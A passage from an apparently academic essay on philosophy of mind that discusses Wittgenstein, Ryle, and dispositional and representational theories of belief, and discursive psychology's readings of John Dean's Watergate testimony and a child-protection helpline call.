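None of these events is the understanding, since the formula might occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and B might understand the series without thinking of any formula. Wittgenstein asks why a further process hidden behind these events should be the understanding, even if we found one that occurred every time. He suggests looking at the circumstances instead. B has learned algebra and has continued other series successfully, and these facts entitle him to say, when the formula occurs to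 him, that he can go on.

"Know" and "understand" also behave differently from verbs for processes. A man can be in pain continuously from Monday to Tuesday, but it is odd to say that he has continuously understood the word "barometer" since Monday. Does a chess player know the rules all day, or only while making a move? And does she know all of them during each move? "Know" is closer to "can" than to "ache". This is a good reason not to think of knowledge as something going on in the mind, but it gives little reason to deny that knowledge is stored, since a book can stay on a shelf for years without anything happening to it.

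Wittgenstein has a separate objection to stored knowledge. He says that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of mind are thinking of a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains why a person can recite it. (He calls such a state a disposition, whereas the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used that word for the tendency itself.) But then we should be able to tell whether the apparatus is in that state either by examining how it is built or by watching what it does. We can tell whether an alarm clock is set, for example, by opening the back or by waiting until seven. A teacher who says that a girl knows the alphabet has heard her recite it and seen her use a dictionary, but has never examined her brain.

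Wittgenstein discusses pupils who are learning to read aloud. One pupil gets a few words right by luck and later becomes reliable. Wittgenstein asks which word was the first that the pupil really read. For a machine such as a player piano, the answer might be the first word after someone connected certain wires. For the pupil, the question has no answer unless we invent a rule, such as counting from the first run of fifty correct words. Wittgenstein imagines an opponent replying that perhaps we simply know too little about the brain, and that knowing more would show us when the connection formed.

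Wittgenstein asks how the opponent knows that there is such a connection in the brain. If he hasn't looked, he is only expressing a conviction about what the explanation must be like. He may well be right, but the teacher did not need to know about any connection to decide that the pupil could read. If doctors found an unexpected arrangement in a fluent reader's brain, they would revise their theory of reading rather than tell him he was illiterate.

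### Criteria and symptoms

The teacher's grounds for her judgment are what Wittgenstein calls criteria, which he contrasts with symptoms. Fodor and Chihara explain the contrast with a basketball example in *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), although they reject his use of it. A spectator who has gone to buy a drink hears the crowd roar and concludes that the home team has scored. The roar is a symptom, because he knows from experience that it goes with scoring, and someone could learn what a basket is without ever hearing about crowds. The ball going through the hoop is a criterion, because someone has to know about that to know what scoring is.

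A criterion need not be a guarantee. In basketball, the ball may go through the hoop when it is out of play, and then nobody has scored. If a defender illegally knocks away a shot on its way down, the referee may award the basket even though the ball never reached the hoop. Similarly, a child who holds her cheek and refuses to chew may be pretending to have toothache to stay at home, but we understand the pretence only because people with toothache behave this way.

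What counts as a criterion and what counts as a symptom can also change. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, finding the bacillus is a criterion and a sore throat is a symptom. Before anybody knew about the bacillus, the sore throat might have been the criterion. Doctors can use the word "angina" well without deciding which is the criterion and which is the symptom.

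Wittgenstein remarks that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria". He denies his opponent's charge that he is a behaviourist in disguise, someone who thinks statements about minds are really statements about behaviour. He says that denying there is a mental process of remembering would mean denying that anybody ever remembers anything. He objects to using the picture of an inner process as a guide to how the word "remember" is used. He thinks we go wrong when we start by speaking of mental processes and leave their nature to later research, because we have then already assumed that remembering is the kind of thing that has hidden stages, like digestion.

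On the resulting position, as Kenny (2013) states it in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, behaviour is evidence for mental life and is not identical with it, but the connection between the two is part of what mental words mean. Fodor and Chihara call this "logical behaviourism", their term for any view that finds a logical or conceptual link between behaviour and mental states. In its strongest form, statements about minds translate into statements about behaviour. They attribute only a weaker form to Wittgenstein, and its holders can believe in pains and memories as firmly as anyone.

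### Having an opinion

Wittgenstein agrees that having an opinion is a state. He asks whether it is a state of the soul or the mind, and answers that it is a state of the person who has the opinion. He finds it more useful to ask how we tell that somebody holds an opinion, when they reached it and whether they have changed it.

What believing consists in varies from case to case. A man who sits down on a chair believes that it will bear him, though he never thinks of its collapsing. A woman who goes on believing in her brother's innocence, in spite of everything he does, may have to struggle with her thoughts every day. A mathematician may believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Wittgenstein tells us to look at what this belief leads him to do, rather than for a feeling of certainty when he reads the sentence. It makes him search for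 a proof, and we can then ask what his searching consists in.

First-person statements of belief raise a special problem. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to say, "It is raining but I do not believe it," even though the sentence could be true, since people often fail to notice the rain. It is absurd only when I say it about myself in the present. My wife can say about me, "It is raining but he does not believe it," and tomorrow I can say about today, "It was raining but I did not believe it."

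If "I believe that it is raining" reports an item I have found in my mind, I should be able to report the item and add that it is inaccurate, just as I can describe a photograph and say that it is misleading. I can do this with my senses, as when I say that a stick in water looks bent but isn't. But Wittgenstein points out that I cannot mistrust my own belief in this way. If English had a verb meaning "to believe falsely", nobody would have a use for "I believe falsely that it is raining".

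Wittgenstein looks at how people use the words. "I believe that it is raining" is an avowal, a first-person statement of a mental state, but we use it in much the same way as "It is raining". If someone asks me whether I believe that it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my mind. She can still learn something about me from my answer, for example that I am likely to take an umbrella, but she could have learned that from "It is raining" too.

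Wittgenstein allows that in unusual circumstances someone might say, "Judging from what I say, this is what I believe." A man who has just seen his results on a test for implicit prejudice might talk like this. He would be learning about his belief from evidence, as other people do, and could consistently add that the belief was false.

Moore's paradox is therefore a problem for the claim that we know our beliefs by inspecting them, but not much of a problem for the claim that they are stored. Anyone who states that it is raining implies that he believes it, and if he then says that he does not, he takes back what he has just implied. This explanation works equally well if his belief is a state of his brain. It would also be absurd to write, "I promise to pay you on Friday and I do not intend to", but we learn nothing from this about what intentions are made of.

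### A mind without traces

Wittgenstein went further in a remark he dictated in 1947, later published in *Zettel*. Klagge finds it so striking that he quotes it at length in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*. Wittgenstein found no supposition more natural than that no brain process corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read a person's thoughts from their brain. He assumed that when someone speaks or writes, impulses go out from the brain that correspond to the words. But he asked why the system should continue further towards the centre, and suggested that the order might arise "out of chaos".

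He compared this to a plant whose seeds always produce plants of the same kind, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. We could predict what would grow only if we knew where the seed had come from. He also imagined recognising a man he had met years before and remembering his name, and asked why anything had to be stored in his own nervous system in the meantime. According to *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'*, he was attacking the assumption that some process must connect a memory with the event remembered, which is shared by people who locate thinking in the brain and people who locate it in a ghostly mind.

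As a guess about biology, this now looks wrong. Seeds do contain molecules that differ between species and help to determine what grows. Damage to particular parts of the brain can leave a person unable to form new memories, which would be hard to explain if remembering left no trace there. But the remark could mean either that there may be no order in the brain behind our thoughts or, more modestly, that there may be no distinct item for each thought, as in the small network that classified sentences about dogs and cats. That network doesn't support the bolder claim, because its weights still caused its answers in an orderly way.

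The argument about understanding doesn't depend on either claim. If the teacher can decide that a girl knows the alphabet without examining her brain, the teacher can do so whether or not that knowledge has a separate trace in the girl's brain.

### Beliefs as hidden causes

Fodor and Chihara think that Wittgenstein answered the sceptic about other minds in the wrong way. The sceptic argues that behaviour has no logical connection to mental states, so nobody can be justified in saying that another person is in pain. Wittgenstein rejected the premise, whereas Fodor and Chihara reject the inference from it. When a physicist looks at tracks in a cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour, and says that a charged particle has passed through, the tracks are not part of what "charged particle" means. She is justified because the particle is the best explanation of the tracks. They think we attribute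 pains, motives and beliefs to people on the same grounds, as causes that explain their behaviour, so we do not need criteria.

They add that criteria have an implausible consequence for science. Researchers found that people often report dreams when woken during periods of rapid eye movement, and began to treat these movements as evidence of dreaming even in sleepers who remembered nothing. If the report on waking is the criterion of dreaming, and a new criterion makes a new concept, then these researchers had adopted a new concept of dreaming. It is more natural to say that they had learned something about dreams. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that symptoms often become criteria and criteria become symptoms, as with angina, and that there may be no definite answer to whether the concept has changed. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the distinction between criteria and symptoms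 less useful for deciding what a word means.

A better reply is that forming the hypothesis requires already knowing what "pain" means. Suppose a child thinks that pain is making his sister cry. If he knows what "pain" means only from his own case, the beetle problem returns. If he understands pain as the state that injuries cause and that makes people cry, the link with behaviour is part of the meaning, which is close to what Wittgenstein wanted.

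Fodor and Chihara can accept a link of this sort if it connects behaviour with a whole network of mental states rather than with each one separately. This is plausible for beliefs. The Muscovite who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may applaud them at a meeting out of fear, because what he does depends on his fears and wishes as well as his opinions. No single kind of behaviour is linked to that belief in the way crying is linked to pain. Their account also fits the case of Alice better, because knowing the criteria for having a reason does not tell us which of her two reasons led her to go to the office.

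However, their hidden causes are not private objects. A particle in a cloud chamber can't be seen, but anyone with the right equipment can investigate it. If beliefs are causes of this kind, other people may sometimes know more about them than the believer does.

### How much of the container is left

Private access is the weakest of the four claims in the container view. We don't need an inner display to explain why we seldom ask people for evidence of what they think. When someone says what he believes, he is usually making a statement about the world, so it would be odd to ask him how he knows that he believes it.

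The claim about where the opinion is located becomes the claim that Mr N.N. himself holds it, rather than any part of him. Most of the processes involved may still take place in his brain, just as a runner's legs carry her round the track although she is the one who wins the race.

The arguments about understanding leave open the hypothesis that the brain stores facts. Kai remembered a fact about snails after several days, and a lasting trace in the brain would explain this. The arguments are only against the idea that we are talking about such a trace when we say that Kai knew the fact all along, since we can say so correctly without having any view about brains.

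As for separateness, we can tell that Henry forgot only where the car keys are during his nap, because he searches every drawer for them and otherwise behaves as usual. We tell his beliefs apart by what he says and does. Only an investigation of his brain could show whether it divides them up in the same way.

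## Ryle and belief as a disposition

Wittgenstein called an opinion a state of the person who holds it but said little about what sort of state it is. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) held that to believe something is to be prone to act, think and feel in many related ways. He thought people look for a hidden item behind these tendencies because they misunderstand what kind of word "believe" is.

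### The visitor who asks for the university

Ryle attacked a doctrine that he traced chiefly to Descartes. It held that a person's body is in space, obeys mechanical laws and can be observed by anyone, whereas the mind is not in space and only its owner can observe its workings. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He thought it rested on a category mistake, which means treating something as belonging to the wrong logical type.

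Ryle's best-known example is a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. He expects another building, but the university is just the way everything he has already seen is organised.

Joining words with "and" can expose a category mistake. A customer may say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Ryle thought that "there are bodies and there are minds" goes wrong in the same way if it means that a person is made of two things. He accepted that mental processes occur, such as doing long division or making a joke. When a clown trips on purpose, the audience admires the tumble itself, not a second performance inside his head. A clumsy man might fall in exactly the same way, but the clown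 has a skill, which is not an event of any kind, visible or hidden.

The story of the visitor explains what a category mistake is, but it doesn't show that anyone makes one about minds. Ryle therefore argued that the doctrine has absurd consequences. If people could observe only their own minds, nobody could tell whether anyone else was sane, yet people could tell this before Descartes wrote. This is a good argument against a ghost, but it is less effective against an inner representation, which might be a brain state that other people could investigate. Looking for such a state need not be a category mistake, just as it isn't one to ask where a car's engine is after seeing its seats, doors and wheels.

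Ryle also discussed the phrase "in my head", which he took to be a metaphor. The rattle of a train may set "Rule, Britannia" running in a passenger's head, but no surgeon could find a little orchestra there. He suggested that we talk this way partly because we hear our own humming and chewing through our heads, and partly because we go on seeing imaginary sights when we shut our eyes. This explanation is plausible for tunes and mental arithmetic, but it does not obviously account for "she has all the dates in her head", which can be true while she is thinking about something else.

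### The regress argument

Knowing how to tie a reef-knot seems different from knowing that the German for "knife" is *Messer*. Ryle thought that philosophers had tried to explain all skill as knowledge of facts. On this "intellectualist legend", as he called it, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle's main argument against it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider, intelligently, a proposition about what to do.
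2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. A man who sees someone drowning and calls to mind a recipe has considered a proposition, but a useless one.
3. By the supposition, he can consider the right proposition intelligently only if he has first considered another one, about how best to think about the problem.
4. The same applies to that earlier step, and to the one before it, without end.
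5. Nobody can complete an endless series of steps before acting, yet people do act intelligently.
6. The supposition is therefore false.

A similar problem arises when the agent applies the proposition. A soldier may accept every principle in Clausewitz and still be a bad general, because he doesn't know how to apply them to the battle in front of him. A further principle about how to apply them would not help, since he would have to apply that one too.

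Ryle concluded that the intelligence of an action lies in how the person performs it. A boy can learn chess by watching other people play and noticing which of his own moves they reject, even if he can't state any of the rules. A boy who can recite the rules but can't make the permitted moves does not know how to play.

The regress also applies to Plato's aviary. A man who wants the right bird has to reach for it intelligently, and if that always required already holding another bird, he could never catch one. But the boy's brain could still represent the rules of chess. A chess computer follows its program without first considering whether to follow it, and rules in the boy's brain might guide his moves in the same way.

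Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a woman who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. They replied that Ryle's regress argument needs two premises: that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and that whoever uses knowledge of a fact contemplates a proposition.

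The premise that doing something requires knowing how to do it is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to digest. The regress therefore continues only if contemplating a proposition is an intentional action. But people often use what they know without intentionally contemplating anything, as when they turn a handle to open a door. If contemplating can be unintentional, it requires no further knowledge how, and the regress stops. Stanley and Williamson concluded that no single reading of "contemplate" makes both premises true.

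Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, thinks that a regress argument similar to Ryle's succeeds, though he does not defend Ryle's own version. Even if no such argument succeeds, Stanley and Williamson have not shown that a chef must recite his recipe before he cooks. They keep the claim that skills are knowledge of facts by denying that we have to consult the facts before we act.

### Thin ice

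Ryle thought that most human dispositions, like hardness, have many different expressions. A hard object resists bending, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who walks into it, whereas glass shows its brittleness in much the same way each time, by shattering. To show what kind of pride Elizabeth Bennet had, Jane Austen had to describe what her heroine did, said, thought and felt in one situation after another.

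Belief works in the same way. Ryle's example in *The Concept of Mind* is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others that it is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from the belief. She is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. We might add that she would not be surprised to hear the ice crack.

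Neither skating warily nor warning others is the same as believing that the ice is thin. A beginner skates warily even on thick ice, and a selfish skater may warn others off to keep the pond to herself. Someone alone on the pond warns nobody but may still believe that the ice is thin. Saying something confidently is not enough for belief either. Ryle describes a man who insists that the ice will bear his weight but shows his doubts by keeping to the edge, calling his children away from the middle and keeping an eye on the lifebelts.

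Ryle argues that we should not infer a hidden act of believing from the fact that we never observe one. He compares believing to being a solicitor. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures, but nobody ever finds him simply solicitoring, and it would be a mistake to conclude that he does it behind locked doors.

Something must still make the skater's reactions belong together. Ryle says that they hang on "a common propositional hook", because we use the words "thin ice" in describing each of them. This way of grouping the reactions doesn't explain why one person has them all. Representationalists explain it by saying that a single inner state produces them.

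Ryle grouped "know" with words for skills and "believe" with words for motives and habits, rather than treating knowing as a stronger form of believing. In his view, to know something is to be equipped to get it right. We can call a belief obstinate, wavering or fanatical, but we can't describe knowledge in these ways. Similarly, we ask *how* someone knows that the ice is thin but *why* he believes it. A skater who knows and one who only believes may give the same warnings, and the difference may not appear until somebody asks them how they found out.

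### Desires and other beliefs

In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that beliefs do not lead to behaviour on their own, and Peter Geach made much the same point. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) gives the example of Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in 25 minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has roughly correct beliefs about the route. Similarly, a skater who believes the ice is thin may head for it if he wants to drown.

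To say what the belief disposes someone to do, we therefore have to mention desires, and to say what a desire disposes someone to do, we have to mention beliefs. This makes any attempt to replace all talk of minds with talk of behaviour circular. Many readers think Ryle hoped to do this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he is generally credited with proposing a form of behaviourism. But his list for the skater includes feelings and imaginings, which are not behaviour.

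Schwitzgebel answers that the circle is harmless if we only want to know when a particular person has a particular belief, because we can then take her other beliefs and desires for granted, as we do in everyday life. This is a fair answer, but it means giving up on explaining what minds are in non-mental terms.

### People who show nothing

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" whose pain is as bad as anyone's but who suppress every involuntary sign of it, such as wincing or crying out. He then imagined others who never even talk about pain, and supposed that scientists might one day test whether they feel any by decoding waves from their brains. If such people are possible, pain is not a disposition to behave in certain ways.

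The argument is about pain, and it is less damaging to a dispositional account of belief. It is more natural to call Kai's belief about snails a disposition than to call a toothache one, because a toothache hurts while it lasts, whereas Kai felt nothing in particular about snails on the days when the subject didn't come up.

The philosopher Galen Strawson nevertheless described a similar case for belief, that of "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. They are a counterexample to the dispositional account only if all the relevant dispositions are dispositions to behave. A weather watcher who believes that it will rain may still feel surprise when the sun comes out, and Schwitzgebel says that without such reactions we would have no reason to think that it believed anything.

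### What makes the skater careful

The demand for a cause is harder to meet. Ryle noted that we can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it, or by saying that it was brittle and so broke when the stone hit it. He thought that explaining an action by a belief was more like citing the brittleness. He called a statement about a disposition an "inference-ticket". If we know that John Doe knows French, for example, we may infer that he understood the French telegram he has just read. We found out that he knows French without discovering any hidden process, and Ryle saw nothing useful that such a process could add.

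Ryle's account describes well what we do when we say that somebody knows French. But if one of two brothers knows French and the other does not, there must be some difference between them even when both are asleep. Glass is brittle because of its structure, and it would be odd if people's dispositions had no similar basis.

Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, supports Ryle's approach with the example of a bank balance. He imagines a man who wonders what containers a bank uses to store "anti-cash" until the regular cash arrives. The man has misunderstood what a balance is. A bank statement indicates what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour the customer's payments up to a certain amount, rather than what is in a vault.

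Dennett is right about the vault, but a bank could hardly make the right payments for a million customers without keeping a record for each one. Such a record is an inner representation, since a wrong entry would make the bank pay the wrong amount. The example supports Ryle's account of what a balance is, but it also shows why someone might expect stored items to underlie a complicated set of dispositions.

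In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that dispositionalists face a dilemma when asked for a cause. A disposition causes nothing until some event triggers it, just as fragility alone never breaks a glass. A dispositionalist might reply that the cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If this is a brain state, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to each belief. If it is a psychological state, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and the dispositionalist has conceded that belief involves representations.

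The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because the causes need not correspond one-to-one with beliefs, as the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained shows. Alice's trip to the office is a bigger problem. She had two reasons to go, and both dispositions were present, so citing them does not tell us which reason she acted on.

### Schwitzgebel's version

Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a character trait. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations, cools down slowly and is quick to feel frustrated. There is nothing more to being hot-tempered than fitting this pattern well enough. Each belief has a pattern of its own, which Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, it includes:

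- dispositions to behave, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer;
- dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty;
- dispositions to enter other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies a belief with a surface pattern rather than with whatever produces the pattern.

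A believer does not always act according to the stereotype. Joe may be too stingy to tell a thirsty guest about the beer, or a gunman may have ordered him to keep quiet. We excuse these exceptions because we expect Joe to behave normally once the guest or the gunman has gone. But if he sincerely tells the guest that he has no beer, we conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no general rule for deciding which exceptions to excuse. He relies on practised judgment, as he thinks scientists do when they apply their generalisations.

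The account is most useful when a person fits only part of a stereotype. For example, Geraldine usually denies, sincerely, that her teenage son Adam smokes marijuana, and she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid and suspicious when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. She is confident of one thing on some occasions and of the opposite on others, which is different from being unsure, as someone might be about the toss of a coin. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described all this, there is no further fact about what she really believes, and "no warehouse in which it might be stored".

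Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is a further fact. In their view, Geraldine has stored the belief that Adam smokes marijuana and the belief that he doesn't in separate parts of her memory, and she draws on different parts at different times. She holds both beliefs even while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. This might explain why her reactions fall into two groups instead of being a jumble. Their view also explains gradual forgetting well. On their account, a man who can no longer recall his old telephone number but recognises it when he sees it still has the number in memory and has lost one way of retrieving it.

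### Spades, clubs and non-diamonds

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also appeal to an experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. Some people had to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards. Others had to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. Both groups had to pick the same cards, but the people with the negative instruction were slower and made more mistakes.

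Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the result to the form of the representations. Someone looking for spades and clubs sees a spade, classifies it as a spade and matches it directly to her belief about the task. Someone looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts probably also classifies the card as a spade, but then has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart, which takes time. A dispositionalist can add slow sorting to the dispositions that go with the negative belief, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this only restates the result.

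The experiment is good evidence that people represent their instructions in a form that affects how they carry them out, but weaker evidence that believing something consists in having such a representation. Suppose Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, sorted cards equally fast under either instruction. We would hardly deny that he believed his task was to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Slow sorting seems to reflect how humans hold this belief, and an alien could hold it in some other way.

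Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would give little weight to what we would say about Rudolfo, because they expect everyday judgments about belief to fail in many cases and think that science should settle what beliefs are. In their view, if representations explain why beliefs form, change and combine as they do, then beliefs are relations to representations.

Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* that cognitive science is still too unsettled for this. He writes that he will abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever find the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he also uses the question about causes against his opponents. A woman who gets up to fetch a beer believes, among other things, that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the kitchen, and that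 there are several bottles in the fridge. If she has stored each of these beliefs separately, there should be a fact about exactly which of them made her get up. In Alice's case it is natural to think that there is such a fact, because seeing an assistant and sending e-mail are quite different reasons. It is much harder to believe that only one of the beer drinker's beliefs made her get up.

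## Discursive psychology and mental words as actions in talk

Ryle and his critics disagreed about what makes it true that a skater believes the ice is thin. Discursive psychologists ask what people are doing when they say such things. A father who tells his friends that his daughter believes the ice is thin may be excusing her for staying on the bank. He may also be hinting that she is wrong, since otherwise he could have said that the ice is thin.

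In *Discursive Psychology*, the Loughborough psychologists Edwards and Potter study talk as a kind of action. They treat mental states as something people talk about rather than as an explanation of why people talk as they do. Most psychologists, by contrast, treat what people say as the product of mental states and try to infer those states from their words.

For example, an interviewer asked a man whether there should be restrictions on immigration. He said there had to be, "unfortunately", and that he would love to see a world where people could go where they liked. A psychologist measuring attitudes might conclude that he had mixed feelings. Edwards and Potter point out that a plain "yes" could have made him sound prejudiced. By presenting his opinion as one he held reluctantly because of the facts, he made it harder to dismiss. Edwards and Potter take no position on whether his reluctance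 was genuine.

Discursive psychologists also object that research on attitudes is often circular. Researchers infer an attitude from people's answers to a questionnaire, then use it to explain other things those people say. The objection is fair, but the reasoning is no longer circular if the answers also predict something quite different, such as how people vote in a secret ballot.

### Three kinds of work

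Potter and Edwards (2003), in *Rethinking cognition*, divide their research into three kinds:

- recasting the standard topics of psychology, such as memory, as things people do in talk and writing;
- studying how people use everyday mental words, such as "angry", "jealous" and "believe";
- studying how people imply motives, doubts and beliefs without naming them.

In *Beyond Cognitivism*, Potter gives two examples of mental words in use. Calling a man sceptical makes his version of events sound cautious and therefore worth believing, while calling him jealous suggests that his account of his relationship is distorted. In both cases, a remark about the man's mind affects what listeners think happened.

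Speakers can also imply a state of mind by describing an action. *Sociolinguistics, Cognitivism, and Discursive Psychology* (Potter and Edwards, 2003) discusses a police interview with a man the police had accused of starting a fight by punching someone on the head. He told the officer that he had been dancing with a girl and had "just clipped this boy's head". "Clipped" suggests a light, accidental touch, so he had implied that he meant no harm before anyone mentioned his intentions. When the officer asked whether he meant he had done it by accident, he replied that he was hardly going to hit someone on the head on purpose.

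Potter, Edwards and Wetherell, in *A Model of Discourse in Action*, describe a similar case from a rape trial. The defence counsel put it to the woman that the club where she had met the defendant was "where girls and fellas meet". She answered, "People go there." Neither mentioned a motive, but his description suggests that she had gone there to find a man, and hers removes that suggestion without contradicting him. A researcher who looked only for words like "want" and "intend" would miss this.

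### John Dean's memory

The best-known example of recasting a psychological topic concerns the Watergate affair. In June 1972 police arrested five men who had broken into the offices of the Democratic National Committee to tap its telephones for President Nixon's campaign. White House officials tried to hide their involvement. A year later John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, who had helped run the cover-up, testified about it to a Senate committee.

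His opening statement was 245 pages long and described dozens of meetings. He said he had worked without notes or a diary, using newspaper cuttings to remind himself what he had been doing at the time. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly recording the conversations in his office.

In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony about two meetings with the published transcripts. One meeting was on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted the five Watergate burglars and only two other men, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean remembered replying that he could not take credit and warning that the matter might one day unravel.

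According to the transcript, almost none of this was said at the start of the meeting, where Dean placed it. Dean later predicted that nothing would "come crashing down", rather than warning Nixon. Nixon eventually praised him for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean's testimony did not include this striking phrase.

Dean's memory was much better for the meeting of 21 March 1973, at which he spent about an hour giving Nixon a prepared report on the cover-up. He remembered the substance well, including his remark that there was a cancer close to the presidency. But he barely mentioned what happened after Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined them. Nixon had said several times that he could get a million dollars to pay the men blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered this but placed it at a meeting eight days earlier.

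Neisser concluded that Dean remembered the gist of a conversation mainly when he had rehearsed it or heard it repeatedly. Otherwise, he tended to remember the meeting he would have liked to have. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that seems to be of one occasion but represents what many occasions had in common. Dean was often wrong about who said what on a given day, but he was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up and wanted it to succeed. Neisser avoided generalising about how much people reconstruct the past, since he had studied one unusually ambitious man in unusual circumstances.

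Edwards and Potter (1992), in *The Chancellor's memory*, argue that we cannot use Dean's testimony as evidence about his memory without first asking what he was doing by giving it. The hearings would help decide who was guilty, and Dean risked becoming the scapegoat. Edwards and Potter think he shaped both his accounts of the past and his remarks about his own memory to deal with this risk, and that no single version can count as his real memory.

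When Senator Howard Baker pressed him about the September meeting, Dean described the two chairs beside the president's desk and who sat in each. He also said he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair and leaned over to Haldeman to say that a million dollars was no problem. Details like these make a witness sound as if he can still see the scene.

At other times Dean was modest about his memory. He told the senators that his mind was not a tape recorder, but that it received the message, a word that fits Reddy's conduit metaphor. Brown and Reavey (2015), in *Dilemmas of Memory*, explain that Edwards and Potter read these shifts between apparently exact recall and modesty as suited to different moments in the hearing. Someone who admits that he can't repeat every word is easier to believe about the rest, and one wrong word does him less damage. The same reading fits Dean's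 claim that he had told Nixon he could not take credit because others had done more difficult things. The claim sounds modest, but to a committee investigating a crime it also implies that others deserve more of the blame.

Locke and Edwards (2003), in *Bill and Monica*, found something similar in President Clinton's grand jury testimony of August 1998. A lawyer asked him whether he had spoken to Monica Lewinsky on the telephone before one of her visits to the White House. Clinton said he did not recall doing so but might well have. This answer presented him as a careful witness, and later evidence of a call would not contradict it.

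Neisser had noticed some of this himself. He suggested that Dean might have claimed to remember Nixon's words because his whole testimony would otherwise have lost credibility. The two approaches conflict only if the question of what Dean was doing replaces the question of what he remembered, since a witness can shift the blame with either an accurate memory or an inaccurate one.

Dean's aims alone also do not easily explain why he was far more accurate about the first hour of the March meeting than about the other meeting, since he described both to the same senators and had the same reasons to want them to believe him. Neisser can explain the difference, because Dean had prepared and rehearsed what he said in March. Edwards and Potter cannot ask why Dean's accuracy differed without treating the transcripts as a record of what really happened, and they object to Neisser's doing so.

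Their reasons are clearer in their other case, a disputed briefing that Nigel Lawson, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave to journalists. The two sides disagreed about what he had said, and each explained the other's version as a mistake. They also argued about a missing tape and about what would count as proof. But the lack of a tape in Lawson's case is no reason to ignore the tapes in Dean's. Brown and Reavey add that discursive psychologists themselves now insist on working from recordings, which they trust much as Neisser trusted the transcripts.

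### "In the very back of your mind"

In a helpline call that Potter and Edwards discuss, a speaker uses the container view of mind to get something done. A woman had called the NSPCC, a British charity that protects children from abuse, about problems with her partner that might go back to his childhood. She had been talking to a child protection officer for more than 43 minutes.

The woman says she once asked her partner whether a certain thing was the explanation, and he told her never to mention it again. The officer calls this extraordinary. When the woman says he got very angry, the officer suggests the word "defensive", and she agrees. She adds that this bothered her too, and she doesn't really know what they are dealing with. She has now given several reasons for suspicion without saying what she suspects.

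The officer then asks whether, "in the very back of your mind", she was "sort of toying with the idea" that her husband might have had something, but doesn't finish the sentence. Potter and Edwards think the unspoken suspicion may be that he had sexually abused members of his family when he was younger. They explain that the officer can raise this as something the woman may or may not be implying, while recognising that she has not said it.

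Each part of the question makes it easier to answer. If the idea was at the very back of her mind, she need not have mentioned it earlier, so the officer isn't accusing her of hiding anything. If she was only toying with it, she hasn't accused her husband. Because the officer breaks off, neither of them has to say the worst part aloud.

The woman replies, "I don't know", and after half a second says it again. This could mean that she doesn't know what her husband did, or that she doesn't know what she thinks. The officer takes it to mean the first, agrees that she doesn't know, and asks whether she is playing with the idea. The woman coughs and says twice that she possibly is. She can now admit to the suspicion without claiming it is true. After another short pause, she says it would bring back all sorts of doubts within families, and the two of them are now discussing the subject.

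The officer's words describe a mind with a front and a back, but nobody in the conversation asks where the back is. Potter and Edwards see no reason to treat the officer's question as a philosophical claim about where thoughts are located. They also think it would be a mistake to say that she was really talking about the woman's dispositions. The officer, a trained counsellor, might well have explained her own words in terms of inner states.

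### Neither asserting nor denying

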